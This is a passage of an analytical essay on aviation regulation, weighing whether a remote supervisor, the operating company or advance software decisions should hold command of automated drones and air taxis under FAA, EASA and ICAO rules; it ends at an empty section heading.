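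The small-drone rule covers flying and commanding separately and limits each to one aircraft at a time, so a supervisor who never touches the controls still breaks it by commanding two drones at once. The rule therefore already recognises the distinction between command and control that defenders of multi-aircraft supervision often draw.

*Part 107 Waivers* lists the limit among the rules that the FAA can waive. One FAA *Certificate of Waiver* allows a person to act as remote pilot in command of more than one small drone at a time, but only for the operations that the certificate describes. It waives only section 107.35, so section 107.19 still applies and the pilot is directly responsible for every drone in the air.

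Early waivers covered one type of drone at one place. In 2019 the FAA gave AiRXOS, a drone-services company within GE Aviation, a nationwide waiver (AviTrader, *AiRXOS receives nationwide approval for multiple unmanned aircraft operations*, 2019). Operators using it could fly several small drones of any type at once at any Part 107 location, if the drones and the site met an FAA-approved checklist. Such a checklist can establish in advance whether a drone has the right equipment, but it is harder to establish whether one person will notice trouble on several drones at once. The requirements AviTrader mentions do include "pilot human factors".

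Most drone-delivery companies need more than a Part 107 waiver because they carry other people's goods for payment beyond the pilot's sight. They obtain a Part 135 certificate, as air taxi firms do, and exemptions from rules that assume a pilot on board. Some of these companies have one pilot in command oversee many drones. Seven drone operators held Part 135 certificates in 2025, according to the FAA's *Drone Normalization* (2026). The FAA describes the present system for flights beyond visual line of sight as case by case, and its strategy gives no standard ratio of pilots to aircraft. The agency plans to replace much of this system with a general rule and to issue further waivers under a 2024 statute.

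These approvals show that the FAA is willing to let one person be pilot in command of several aircraft at once. They are weaker evidence that it would allow as many for air taxis. Each approval depends on one company's drones, software and flying area. A failure of either a parcel drone or an air taxi endangers people on the ground and other air traffic, but an air taxi failure also endangers the four to six people on board.

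### European and international rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafts the EU's aviation rules, accepts one pilot for several aircraft more readily. *Introduction of a regulatory framework for the operation of drones* (Opinion 03/2023) assumes that "a human is always in command", because EASA excludes autonomous operations. It also assumes that a remote pilot may control several aircraft at once, even aircraft of different types and from different companies.

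EASA defines command as an individual's authority to direct, coordinate and control the tasks a flight requires. Control means managing and carrying out those tasks in line with that authority. One person may do both, or a company may divide them among its staff. EASA assumes that control of an aircraft can pass from one remote pilot to another, but it does not consider a handover of command.

An EASA opinion contains draft rules that the agency submits to the European Commission, which decides whether to adopt them as law. The operating rules in this opinion are for air taxis with a pilot on board, so it does not authorise anyone to carry passengers under a remote supervisor.

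Parts of the opinion are also hard to reconcile with its own assumption about human command. EASA renames the ground equipment from "command unit" to "control and monitoring unit" to match its definitions. It explains that the new term also covers equipment that can only monitor an aircraft flying with more automation, "up to complete autonomy". It is unclear how a person could command a flight with equipment that only lets them watch it.

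The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for international flying, takes a much stricter position. Its first standards for operating remotely piloted aircraft internationally, in Annex 6, Part IV, took effect in July 2024 and apply from 26 November 2026, according to Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*. A country that cannot comply must notify ICAO, so some countries may not enforce all the standards from that date.

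The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji has copied the standards into its *Operation of Aircraft* (2025). The company must designate a remote pilot in command for each flight. Only one person may hold that position for an aircraft at a time, though it may pass to another pilot during the flight. The company must not let that person control more than one aircraft at a time. The remote pilot in command is responsible for the aircraft's operation and safety from when it is ready to move until it has come to rest and its main propulsion is off. The provision makes no exception for a lost link.

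A company would struggle to argue that the one-aircraft limit does not apply to supervisors who command many aircraft but control none. The argument would rest on the standard's wording, which restricts how many aircraft a remote pilot in command may "control", and on EASA's definitions, which allow a person to command an aircraft that someone else controls. But ICAO defines the remote pilot in command as a remote pilot, and a remote pilot as someone who manipulates the flight controls "as appropriate". Under the company's reading, the limit would also disappear once automation took over the controls, which is when companies most want to add aircraft.

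The standards do not prohibit Wisk's plan, however. They cover international flights by certificated aircraft, although ICAO encourages countries to apply them to domestic flights, and they do not yet support flights with people on board. They are a first edition, and ICAO intends to add to them as the technology matures. The expert panel that drafts them was still completing its basic technical provisions in March 2026, according to a former official quoted by Unmanned Airspace (2026). The limit seems to reflect what ICAO's member states could agree was prudent for a first set of rules, and it does not show that one person could never safely command two aircraft.

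### The captain and the autopilot

The usual defence of multi-aircraft command compares the supervisor to an airline captain, who stays in command while a co-pilot or autopilot flies. A supervisor could likewise keep command authority while automation held all the control authority. Blanks and colleagues draw this distinction between command and control, and find it in EASA's opinion too. The group that wrote the white paper included staff of Wing, a drone-delivery company, and Wisk, both of which would benefit if regulators accepted the idea. The comparison therefore needs close examination, although the companies' interest in it does not make it wrong.

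A captain can disconnect the autopilot, which stops whatever it was doing wrong and lets a person fly the aircraft another way. The supervisor of an aircraft like Wisk's can't take over the flying and can at best replace one automated plan with another. That is enough if the aircraft is flying well but towards the wrong place, but a new plan won't help if the fault is in the software that carries out every plan.

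The comparison with a co-pilot has a different weakness, because a co-pilot is a trained person who sees the same weather and instruments as the captain and can say that something looks wrong. EASA's definition allows a commander to act either by carrying out the flight directly or by directing "other individuals/organisations". Software is neither, so a supervisor who directs only software must count as carrying out the flight directly, though this poorly describes someone who approves a route and watches a screen.

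A captain also has only one aircraft, and can drop everything else when its autopilot behaves strangely. Some commanders, such as admirals, have charge of several vehicles at once, but each ship in a fleet has its own captain, who can act while the admiral is busy elsewhere. The supervisor's aircraft have no captain on board to act while the supervisor attends to another one.

A supervisor who is busy with one aircraft can leave the others unmanaged, much as a lost link would. ICAO standards count a link as lost when, for longer than a set decision time, it is too poor for the remote pilot to "actively manage the flight in a safe and timely manner". A supervisor who spends three minutes on the telephone about one air taxi is not actively managing the other two during that time. If the links to those two aircraft had failed for as long, they might well have been sending code 7400, and controllers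 would have known to keep other traffic away. Aircraft send no such code when their supervisor is occupied.

### What command requires

Defenders of the view can reply that command has never required hands on the controls. This is legally correct, since the US definition of a pilot in command doesn't mention the controls. It also fits modern airliners, many of which are fly-by-wire, meaning that the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which then move the control surfaces. A captain who cannot bypass these computers is still in command of the aircraft. Blanks and colleagues list fly-by-wire among the tasks that automation already performs, but not among their examples of automation that a pilot can overrule in flight.

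The supervisor's lack of a control stick is therefore a weaker objection than it first seems. But even if a person can be in command without manual control, it does not follow that they can be in command without any power over the aircraft. Final authority over a flight means little if the supervisor's decisions cannot change what the aircraft does.

A supervisor must first be able to refuse a flight before take-off, with enough information and time to refuse it for good reasons. Someone who must accept a new mission intent every two minutes, based on a summary on a screen, can formally refuse but lacks the information and time to judge when to do so.

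In the air, the supervisor must at least be able to divert an aircraft, make it wait and make it land immediately. These commands must work even when they break a flight rule, since the supervisor could not otherwise use the emergency power in section 91.3. Software could reasonably warn that a command breaks a rule and ask for confirmation, but if it can reject the command for that reason alone, the engineers who set its limits have the final say. Limits that keep the aircraft from stalling or hitting the ground are compatible with the supervisor's command, because they protect the supervisor's ability to carry out any decision. Some fly-by-wire airliners have similar protections, and their captains remain in command.

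This minimum cannot include every manoeuvre. A supervisor may have too little time to usefully overrule an aircraft that is avoiding a collision. Captains also leave some things to systems that act faster than they can, such as the computers that correct the aircraft's balance many times a second. Command is about decisions that allow time to think, such as whether to continue towards a storm or which airfield to use when a passenger is sick.

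The supervisor must also be able to use these powers in time on any one aircraft while responsible for the others. The number of aircraft therefore affects whether the supervisor is in command, as well as how many staff are needed. A licence or job title cannot establish how many aircraft one person can command, because the limit varies with conditions. A supervisor might be in command of three aircraft on quiet flights but not of the same three in stormy weather.

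A lost link is the hardest case, because the pilot loses every means of intervening at once. ICAO requires the aircraft to follow a pre-programmed and predictable path, and the remote pilot must notify air traffic control as soon as practicable. The pilot stays responsible, which is defensible if the pilot was actively managing the flight, the interruption is short, and the pilot knew beforehand what the aircraft would do. It is much harder to defend if the supervisor could not have intervened for most of the flight even with a perfect link.

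Blanks and colleagues leave open how far someone who can never take direct control can do the job of a pilot in command. By the standard described here, a supervisor with working links to three air taxis and the power to divert any of them in time could do the job. Someone who watches thirty aircraft and can only acknowledge their alerts could not, even if the company called them pilot in command of all thirty.

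## The view that the operating company should be responsible

If nobody can truly command thirty aircraft at once, the obvious alternative is to hold the operating company responsible. It buys the aircraft, configures the software, writes the procedures and decides how many flights each supervisor will watch. Supporters of this view want the company to be responsible for every flight, and the supervisor only for doing an assigned job properly.

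### The case for the company

A supervisor may be unable to influence an aircraft because no suitable command exists, the link is down or there is too little time. The company's decisions before take-off usually affect all three, for example when it buys an aircraft without manual controls, approves a route with patchy radio coverage or gives one person twenty flights to watch.

Suppose a parcel company has 60 drones in the air and three people supervising 20 each. A storm arrives earlier than forecast, and within a minute five of one supervisor's drones need a decision about where to land. She deals with four. The fifth gets no instruction, so it follows its default procedure and lands on a road, where a car hits it. She might have taken the alerts in a better order, but that would probably have left a different drone waiting. The company could have prevented the collision by delaying the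 launch, giving her fewer drones or choosing software with a safer default.

Companies can also see patterns that a single supervisor cannot. If the automation picked a dangerous landing site once in every 100,000 flights, a supervisor who handled 50 flights a shift would meet the fault about once in 2,000 shifts, or roughly nine years of full-time work. A company that made 5,000 flights a day would meet it every 20 days. The supervisor could do the job well for years without learning of the fault, while the company would have the evidence of it and the power to ground the fleet until someone fixed it.

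Another argument concerns incentives. The company saves money each time it assigns its supervisors more aircraft. If the supervisors alone were held responsible for the resulting mistakes, the company would keep the savings and carry little of the risk.

US law already partly reflects this view, since it makes an airline responsible for operational control. But it also requires a captain on every flight, whose final authority the company cannot take away. Company responsibility becomes a real alternative only without the captain's role, which US regulators have now proposed removing for drones.

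### What Part 108 would require

The FAA (2025) proposed a rule on 7 August 2025 for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight (90 FR 38212). Most of it would form a new Part 108 of the aviation rules. It covers parcel delivery, farming, aerial surveying, public-safety and other civic work, training, demonstrations, flight testing and recreation. It does not cover carrying passengers, so air taxis like Wisk's would need different rules.

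The rule was not yet final on 3 December 2026, and the final version may differ from the proposal. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the White House office that reviews regulations had been examining the final version since 10 July and that the FAA had until 7 December to issue it.

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* summarises the proposal for drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). Drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) including their load and would fly no higher than 400 feet (about 120 metres) above the ground. A company with a small, lower-risk operation would need a permit, which the FAA could issue quickly. A company with heavier or faster aircraft, or a larger fleet, would need an operating certificate. To get one, it would need a training programme and a safety management system, which is a formal process for finding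 hazards and reducing their risks.

Most of the duties fall on the company. Before flying, it must obtain approval for its flying area, estimate its number of daily flights, make sure the area has adequate radio coverage, and prepare procedures for lost links. It must keep a record of every flight, including its path and the names of the staff assigned to it. It must also tell the FAA about unplanned landings, losses of control or communication, and any flight that causes more than $500 of damage to property.

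*The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), a white paper by an aviation lawyer, describes the proposal as moving responsibility for safety from the individual remote pilot to the company. Pilot Institute, a training firm, describes it as moving responsibility from the FAA to the companies, which would have to enforce compliance among their own staff. Both descriptions fit, because the FAA would no longer license each person who oversees a flight and so would depend more on the company to choose and train people well.

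Two jobs replace the remote pilot in command. The operations supervisor looks after the safety and security of the whole operation, makes sure that it follows the rules and stays within the aircraft's operating limits, and checks that staff are properly trained. Flight coordinators oversee the drones in the air and intervene when necessary to keep them safe. Neither job requires an FAA pilot certificate. The company decides who has the skills to direct its flights, but both jobs require a security check by the Transportation Security Administration, which may include fingerprints and a search for criminal records.

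The proposal, as quoted by Pilot Institute, makes the operations supervisor "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" how safely and securely the company flies its drones. The FAA took this wording almost word for word from section 91.3, where it describes the pilot in command. The proposal gives one person final authority over the entire fleet, rather than over "that aircraft" as in section 91.3.

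Summaries of the proposal differ on whether every flight would need a coordinator. The FAA's fact sheet lists the coordinator as one of two positions it would require, under a heading about "certified operators", and Pilot Institute also says that approved companies must fill both. According to Autonomy Global's *Introducing The FAA's BVLOS NPRM to Unleash U.S. Drone Dominance*, companies would designate coordinators only "where needed". If that is right, a company might lawfully fly a highly automated drone with nobody assigned to watch it. Nilsson places the operations supervisor in proposed section 108.305 but Pilot Institute places it in 108.35, so the number needs checking against the Federal Register.

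The proposal sets no fixed number of drones per coordinator. Nilsson, citing section 108.210(b), reports that a coordinator may not oversee more aircraft than they can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. The FAA would judge proposals to fly several drones at once case by case. Most permits also limit fleet size to between one and 100 aircraft, depending on the type of work, but this does not determine how many aircraft one person may oversee.

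A test based on safe management is better than a fixed number of drones, because the number a coordinator can manage safely changes with the weather. Its weakness is that the company will usually supply the evidence for the number it wants. The FAA can refuse, but a reviewer reading one company's application may find it hard to tell whether a coordinator could cope with 20 drones or only 12.

### Final authority over flights that nobody in charge is watching

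Part 108 would relieve the coordinator of much of the responsibility that a pilot in command carries. The operations supervisor would answer for every flight but might be watching none of them, so responsibility and influence could still lie with different people. In the storm example, the supervisor could be in a meeting when the fifth drone lands on the road. The coordinator would know about the drone, but final authority would rest with a supervisor who was unaware that a decision was needed.

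Defenders of the proposal can point out that airlines have worked in a similar way for decades. A director of operations is responsible for hundreds of flights a day and watches hardly any of them, but has considerable influence through procedures, training and the choice of staff. A director who learns that crews are landing in unsafe winds can lower the wind limit for the whole airline that afternoon. An operations supervisor could do the same for drones, or ground every aircraft that uses a faulty software version.

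The comparison supports part of the proposal by showing that a manager can reasonably answer for how a company prepares and supervises its flights without seeing each one. But every flight under an airline's director of operations also has a captain, who can depart from the director's procedures in an emergency without asking permission. The director therefore answers for the system, while the captain makes the final decisions in flight. Part 108 would give both roles to the operations supervisor.

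This could cause trouble when the supervisor and the coordinator disagree. Suppose a coordinator thinks a drone is behaving oddly and wants to land it in an empty field. The supervisor, reached by telephone, thinks the fault is in the display and wants the drone to finish its delivery. An airline captain in the coordinator's position would land and explain later. Under the quoted wording, the supervisor's decision would stand, even though the coordinator has the better view of the drone and the supervisor is also a manager with customers and schedules to think about.

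A company could solve much of this with its own procedures. It could let a coordinator stop any flight without asking permission, and let the supervisor overrule a coordinator only when the coordinator decides to continue. The supervisor would keep final authority over the fleet, but in practice nobody could use that authority to keep a doubtful flight in the air. The FAA could require such a procedure when it approves an operation, which would be safer than leaving the choice to each company.

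The two jobs also require different qualifications. Section 119.67 of the US rules normally requires an airline's director of operations to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, the highest grade of pilot licence, and to have several years of recent management experience. According to Pilot Institute, an operations supervisor could qualify through training, experience or expertise. This lower standard may be reasonable for a firm with three small survey drones, but it is harder to justify for a company that flies 600 kg aircraft over towns, because its supervisor would have no captains to catch a bad procedure.

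The problem mostly disappears at the smallest companies. If one person owns the firm, supervises its operations and watches its only drone, that person has responsibility, final authority and influence, much as a pilot does. Nilsson notes that the proposal exempts a sole certificate holder who performs every function from several of the safety-management requirements. The company view makes the most difference in large fleets, where the person held responsible is least involved in monitoring the aircraft.

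### The comparison with outsourced maintenance

The ASTM committee's white paper compares a company that relies on automation to an airline that sends an engine to an outside workshop but remains accountable for the overhaul.

The legal part of the comparison is sound. Section 121.363 of the US airline rules makes the airline primarily responsible for the airworthiness of its aircraft, even when it contracts maintenance to a workshop. Legislators could apply the same rule to software for automated flight. The company could not then defend itself by saying it had bought the software from someone else, though the manufacturer might have duties of its own.

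The practical half of the argument is weaker, because the workshop makes all its decisions before the engine flies again, whereas software makes its decisions in the air. Even if a company inspects the software beforehand, it cannot check which landing site the software will choose in a storm.

This contrast is less complete than it seems. Maintenance errors also escape inspection, and a badly tightened bolt may hold for fifty flights before it fails. A company can also learn a good deal about software before a flight by running thousands of simulated landings, trying a new version on a few aircraft first, and comparing the automation's choices with those of experienced pilots. An airline that overhauls an engine and a company that installs software both rely on tests that leave some risk.

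If an overhauled engine fails in flight, the crew shuts it down, chooses an airport and lands. But on a highly automated aircraft, software also does most of that work, so an error in the software can remove the protection against other errors. The company has therefore delegated both the task and much of the ability to recover from a mistake in it.

Software faults also spread differently from maintenance errors. If a mechanic installs a part incorrectly, the error affects one engine, and the airline can check the other engines that mechanic worked on. A software fault is present in every aircraft running the faulty version from the day of the update. Several aircraft may meet the same conditions, such as a storm over one city, and make the same mistake within minutes, so a coordinator who could handle one bad landing might face six.

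The comparison is even harder to apply to the automated data service providers in Part 108, which companies could hire to help keep their drones clear of other aircraft. The FAA would approve and regulate these providers, much as it certifies repair stations, and a company could also act as its own provider. But a provider works while the drone is flying, so if its service fails to report another drone, the company may not find out until the two aircraft are close together. Nilsson notes that providers may also depend on outside vendors they do not directly control.

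A company in that position can still prepare for bad decisions. It can choose a provider with a backup system, keep enough distance between its routes to survive a short outage, and make its drones land if the data stop. It can then answer for how well it has prepared. That responsibility is more realistic than a promise that someone has checked each decision, which is how the maintenance comparison might be understood.

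The white paper makes accountability depend on the company's understanding of its automation. For that, a company would need to know which software version each aircraft was running and what had changed from the previous version. The FAA's fact sheet lists software revisions among the records that data service providers must keep and configuration records among those that manufacturers must keep, but it lists neither among the drone company's records. An investigator might have to combine files from three firms to find out why a drone landed where it did. A company that expects to be held responsible for the flight would be wise to secure access to the other two firms' records in its contracts.

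### The European rule on allocating tasks

European law addresses the problem without an operations supervisor. Implementing Regulation 2019/947 governs drone flights in the EU, and its "specific" category covers flights that are too risky for the basic rules but do not need full certification. Point UAS.SPEC.050 requires the company to designate a remote pilot for each flight in this category. For autonomous operations, the company must instead ensure that responsibilities and tasks are "properly allocated" throughout the flight, following its own procedures.

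The tasks are mainly those of the remote pilot, listed in point UAS.SPEC.060. Before take-off, somebody or something must check the airspace and the surroundings and confirm that the drone is in a safe condition. During the flight, the drone must avoid crewed aircraft and stop flying when it would endanger people or other aircraft. The regulation does not require the company to give all these tasks to one person. The company could have a technician check the drone, an office check the airspace, and the drone's own equipment avoid collisions.

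This approach has an advantage over the US proposal because the company must work out who or what will perform each task, and no individual receives final authority over flights they cannot see. Its weakness is that even a complete list of tasks may not cover unexpected events, whereas a commander's duty covers whatever the list omits. For example, if a building on the route catches fire, the company's procedures may assign weather, traffic and battery checks to different people but give nobody the job of deciding whether to turn back.

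The provision also applies to fewer flights than its wording might suggest. The regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. A drone with a supervisor who can divert it does not meet that definition, however rarely the supervisor acts, so the company must still designate a remote pilot. Under EASA's guidance, a flight does not become autonomous merely because its link has failed. A company that wanted to use the task-allocation rule would therefore have to remove the supervisor's ability to intervene, which seems contrary to the rule's safety purpose.

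### Objections from pilots and drone companies

The federal docket recorded 1,025,014 public comments on Part 108, while Huber (2025), in *Part 108*, counted nearly 3,100. Mass campaigns with near-identical letters probably explain most of the gap. According to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*, the FAA does not give duplicates extra weight, and more than half of the comments dealt with right of way. Who should be responsible for a flight received less attention, but several objections are relevant to it.

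According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), many drone companies complained that the proposal in effect rules out direct control by a pilot, because coordinators would send high-level commands through simplified screens. This would be a problem for an inspection company whose pilot steers a drone around a damaged bridge by hand and wants to fly it slightly out of sight. The pilot fully controls a single drone, so moving responsibility to the company would not solve a problem in that case.

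Supporters could answer that the FAA designed Part 108 for large automated fleets and that other pilots can keep using the small-drone rules. But DLA Piper also reports that the proposal would end new waivers for flying beyond visual line of sight under the small-drone rules. The inspection company could then use its pilot only where the pilot can see the drone. Industry associations asked the FAA for a simpler transition that would recognise the safety records of companies already flying under waivers.

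DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, published a proposal to keep most of Part 108 as it is but add a separate category for low-risk flights. Each of these flights would have a certificated remote pilot in command, who would be responsible for it and would either fly by hand or use simple pre-programmed routes. The proposal shows that a regulator could hold pilots responsible for flights they control while holding a company responsible for a fleet that nobody controls in the same sense. It would be difficult to draw the line so that a company could not classify its staff as pilots just to pass responsibility back to them.

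Because coordinators hold no individual licence, they have less to lose than pilots by agreeing to a dangerous flight that an employer insists on, and less standing to refuse it. Supporters can reply that a company has as much reason to protect its permit or certificate as a pilot has to protect a licence, and that a large company is more able to fix the cause. That is true of the company as a whole, but it is little help to a coordinator on a night shift whose manager wants the deliveries finished. Airlines show that individual licences and company responsibility are compatible, so the FAA could require a simple coordinator's certificate without making coordinators pilots in command.

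Drone companies also object to the individual checks. According to the aviation magazine FLYING, they consider the security vetting too extensive because it would apply to such a wide range of staff. Coordinators would thus have to provide more evidence that they are trustworthy than that they can manage several drones in trouble. A practical test of that ability would address the pilots' concern more directly than a longer background check.

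Supporters of the proposal also argue that the present system is worse. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the drone industry association AUVSI, describes a patchwork of waivers and exemptions that has limited the growth of these flights. A general rule would at least give every company the same published duties. This is a good argument for having a rule, but it applies equally to a rule that keeps a remote pilot in command.

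Pilots of crewed aircraft worry mostly about collisions. Today they can expect drones to give way. Ryan explains that under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to give way to a drone. This would not apply to aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, in the busiest airspace, or over the most densely populated areas. NAAA's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025), a statement by the agricultural pilots' association, warns that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft".

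The dispute shows a limit of holding the operating company responsible. A company can answer for its own aircraft, staff and procedures, but the right-of-way change would make pilots outside the company partly responsible for avoiding collisions. The pilot of a crop-spraying aircraft, for example, has no contract with the drone company, has probably never read its procedures and may be unable to see a small drone in time to turn. If the two aircraft collide, the company could argue that the pilot should have given way, even though its own equipment might have prevented the accident more easily.

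Groups representing crewed aviation want the FAA to shift more of that work back to the drones. In a list of shared concerns published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025), they ask that all drones flying beyond visual line of sight, in all airspace, carry detect-and-avoid equipment that can find aircraft that do not broadcast. The proposal would require this equipment only in some airspace. Another option is portable transmitters for crewed aircraft, which AVweb reports were discussed at FAA meetings with drone manufacturers in January 2026. The groups fear that the rule could take effect before the transmitters are widely available.

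The FAA has not dismissed these concerns. It reopened comments on transmitters and right of way until 11 February 2026. If the operating company is responsible, it makes more sense to put equipment on the drone than a transmitter on every other aircraft. The company decides where and how often to fly, earns money from the flights and can spread the cost of a sensor over thousands of deliveries, while a farmer's pilot would have to buy a device to be safe from another company's drones.

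## The view that command can be exercised in advance

The operating company and the manufacturer decide so much before take-off that some people in the industry wonder whether those decisions could count as command. On this view, people command a flight in advance by choosing and approving what the automation will do in each case they can foresee. When a drone turns back in strong wind, for example, it is carrying out a decision that somebody had time to think through weeks earlier.

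The supervisor could still be the commander, because a supervisor who accepts the mission intent adopts the planned responses and so decides in advance what happens if the link fails. Or there could be no individual commander, because the company, the manufacturer and the regulator decided together. Blanks and colleagues raise both possibilities as open questions. They ask whether a pilot's authority has to be "real time", and whether a pilot could decide beforehand to break a rule by configuring the aircraft's response. They suggest only that a company might have authority over actions it specified in advance, though not over exactly when they happen.

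Ships offer a precedent. A captain who goes to bed leaves written orders for the officer on watch, such as what course to keep and how far to stay from other vessels, and remains in command while asleep. The orders usually also require the officer to wake the captain if in doubt, and the officer may have doubts about something the orders never mentioned. Software, however, can call for help only in conditions its developers have designed it to recognise, and only while the link is working.

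### How an early decision reaches the aircraft

An aircraft waiting to land at a busy destination must leave for an alternate while it still has enough energy to get there safely. On an airliner, the manufacturer publishes the fuel consumption, the airline sets the reserves and the captain decides when to stop circling. For an autonomous air taxi, engineers might program the aircraft to leave with at least 15% of its battery charge, and the company might raise the figure to 20% on its own routes. A contingency procedure would set the order of the alternates. The regulator would approve the software and the procedure, and the supervisor, if there was one, would accept a plan that contained both. In flight, the software would only compare the charge with the set figure, because other people would have made the captain's part of the decision earlier.

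Aviation has two ways of showing that such a decision is safe. Design assurance achieves safety through how engineers design and build a system. Operational assurance achieves it through procedures for making decisions in service and training people to follow them. On a conventional aircraft, the manufacturer does most of the design assurance and the airline does most of the operational assurance.

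The work of engineers and pilots is already interdependent, because engineers make assumptions about how pilots will respond. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues explain in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that the usual hazard analysis must describe the crew's likely response to each failure. The certification rules for large aeroplanes also require equipment to behave predictably and to let the crew intervene. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked two standards committees to improve how aircraft development and safety assessment account for human reactions, because crews do not always react as designers expect.

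Without a crew, the hazard analysis can no longer rely on a pilot to divert the aircraft. Software has to do it, and the engineers have to show that it chooses well among the alternates. Airlines used to ensure good choices by training captains and checking them in simulators. Blanks and colleagues therefore expect parts of operational assurance to blend with design assurance, and doubt that the usual software standards will transfer easily to tasks such as adapting to weather and traffic. They also ask whether keeping the two kinds of assurance separate might make approval easier. This would be difficult for the 20% figure because it is both a software setting and an operating procedure.

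The merger also affects how quickly a company can correct a bad decision. If winter flights show that 20% is too little, the company can raise the figure. But if the software estimates the remaining energy wrongly, the company may have to wait for the manufacturer to write, test and gain approval for a new version. Until then, the company must ground the aircraft, restrict their flights, or let them keep following a decision it knows is poor.

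Artificial intelligence (AI) makes advance approval harder still. Reporting on a 2024 consultation, the Law Gazette noted concerns that AI would be difficult to certify because its behaviour is hard to predict and explain. Command in advance means choosing the aircraft's response beforehand, which nobody can do without knowing roughly what that response will be. A company could still set firm limits on an unpredictable system, such as areas it may never enter, but it would have decided only what the aircraft must not do.

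### Emergencies that call for breaking a rule

A close British equivalent of the power in section 91.3 to break a flight rule in an emergency allows a pilot in command to depart from the rules of the air when this is "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety". Whether a departure is necessary depends on the facts, according to *Aviation autonomy* (2024), a consultation paper from the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales. To program the same power, engineers would have to foresee every situation the aircraft might meet and work out in advance the right interpretation of each rule and its exceptions. They would also have to turn human discretion and personal values into formal instructions.

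Defenders of command in advance can avoid part of this problem by having regulators approve departures from the rules beforehand. Blanks and colleagues suggest that a company could include such contingency actions in its operations specification, the document in which the regulator approves how it may fly. For example, an air taxi with an overheating battery might be allowed to fly below the normal minimum height to reach a landing site. But once the regulator has approved this, the descent is no longer a departure from the rules, because the rules now include an exception for hot batteries. Regulators can keep adding exceptions, but pilots have their emergency power mainly for situations that no exception covers.

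Such situations are fairly common among serious incidents. Neogi and colleagues cite research on major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases, or about a quarter of all the incidents, the crew had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. Even in a mature industry, then, approved procedures do not cover every situation, and people have to handle the rest. Because the sample contains only flights that pilots saved, it cannot show how often pilots make matters worse, or how often automation would have coped.

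Even a relevant procedure may not fit the circumstances. In January 2009, geese disabled both engines of a US Airways airliner less than two minutes after it left New York's LaGuardia Airport. The crew had a checklist for losing both engines, but it was written for use at a much greater height, and the pilots had time to complete only part of it. They landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

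Airline law qualifies the claim by Blanks and colleagues that only the pilot in command may deviate from the rules in flight. Section 121.557 covers emergencies on scheduled airline flights. Its first paragraph, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Emergencies*, allows the pilot in command to depart from company procedures, weather minimums and the FAA's rules as far as safety requires. Under the second paragraph, according to an older copy on RisingUp, a dispatcher who learns of an emergency needing immediate action must tell the pilot, find out what the pilot has decided and have the decision recorded. A dispatcher who cannot communicate with the pilot must declare an emergency and take "any action that he considers necessary under the circumstances".

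The second paragraph does not mention breaking rules, but the third requires the pilot or dispatcher who declared the emergency to report "any deviation" in writing. The natural reading is that a dispatcher who cannot reach the pilot may also depart from the rules. The FAA confirmed in a legal interpretation that this is a fallback power, and that a dispatcher may not declare an emergency against the pilot's judgement.

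Section 121.559, also on RisingUp, gives the same power to "appropriate management personnel" who cannot reach the pilot of a charter flight with a flight following service. The FAA has also acknowledged that the usual limits on staff other than the captain may not suit an incident of national significance, when the response may involve many flights.

These exceptions give little support to the idea of command in advance, because in each case a person decides during the emergency, knowing what is happening. They are a better precedent for a supervisor whose command link has failed. With the dispatcher's power, that supervisor could, for example, lawfully ask a closed airfield to open, but with no captain aboard, nobody could use the power to steer the aircraft.

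### Air traffic instructions that are unsafe for the aircraft

During the Hudson emergency, a controller offered the captain runways at two airports. The captain declined both because he judged that the aircraft could not reach them. The controller's offers were sensible, but he could not know how far the damaged aircraft would glide.

Less dramatic versions of this problem can arise on ordinary flights, because controllers and pilots look after different dangers. *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations* (Lacher, 2025) compiles the ideas of an expert group convened by NASA, though they are not NASA's official position. It cites ICAO's principle that it must be clear who keeps an aircraft away from each hazard. Air traffic control may be responsible for separating an aircraft from other traffic, while its pilot or operator is responsible for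 avoiding bad weather and high ground. Controllers do not necessarily know the exact weather in their own airspace, so an instruction that solves a traffic problem can expose the aircraft to another danger.

Suppose an air taxi is seven minutes from landing and has enough energy to fly for 12 more minutes before it must divert to an alternate. To make room for an ambulance helicopter, a controller asks it to fly a detour that adds 12 nautical miles. At 120 knots the detour takes six minutes, so the aircraft would need 13 minutes to land and would reach its energy limit one minute before landing. If it accepted the instruction and then followed its diversion rule, it might turn across the path the controller was trying to clear.

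A pilot would answer "unable", the standard word for declining an instruction, and could offer to wait in place for two minutes. Software could do the same arithmetic, probably faster, and could follow a rule to refuse any instruction that would use the energy reserve. Command in advance works well for measurable limits like this one.

The pilot can also weigh the controller's reason against the limit. If the helicopter is carrying a dying patient and the nearest alternate is close, a pilot might accept the detour and use some of the reserve. The company could write a rule for ambulance helicopters too, but a controller's next request might concern a runaway balloon, a police operation or an airliner with a failed radio. The controller often explains the reason in a spoken sentence, and the best answer may be a compromise that neither side had thought of beforehand.

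A supervisor can make that judgement only with a good understanding of the particular flight. Lacher's group warned that a remote pilot with aircraft in several control sectors might confuse aircraft or controllers. The experts also doubted that speech-recognition tools would give the pilot enough awareness to accept and follow instructions properly.

They discussed two ways round the problem. Aircraft could use detect-and-avoid equipment and shared flight plans to separate themselves from other traffic, as pilots flying by sight do today, and so receive few instructions. Remote pilots would still have to be reachable for unusual calls. Or the company could give an aircraft its own pilot again for an emergency or a busy phase such as landing, at least while these operations are new. It would then need enough spare pilots, and each would have to understand the situation quickly. Both ideas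 depend heavily on automation, but neither relies on it alone to deal with a controller's unexpected request.

### A diversion rule and a gas leak

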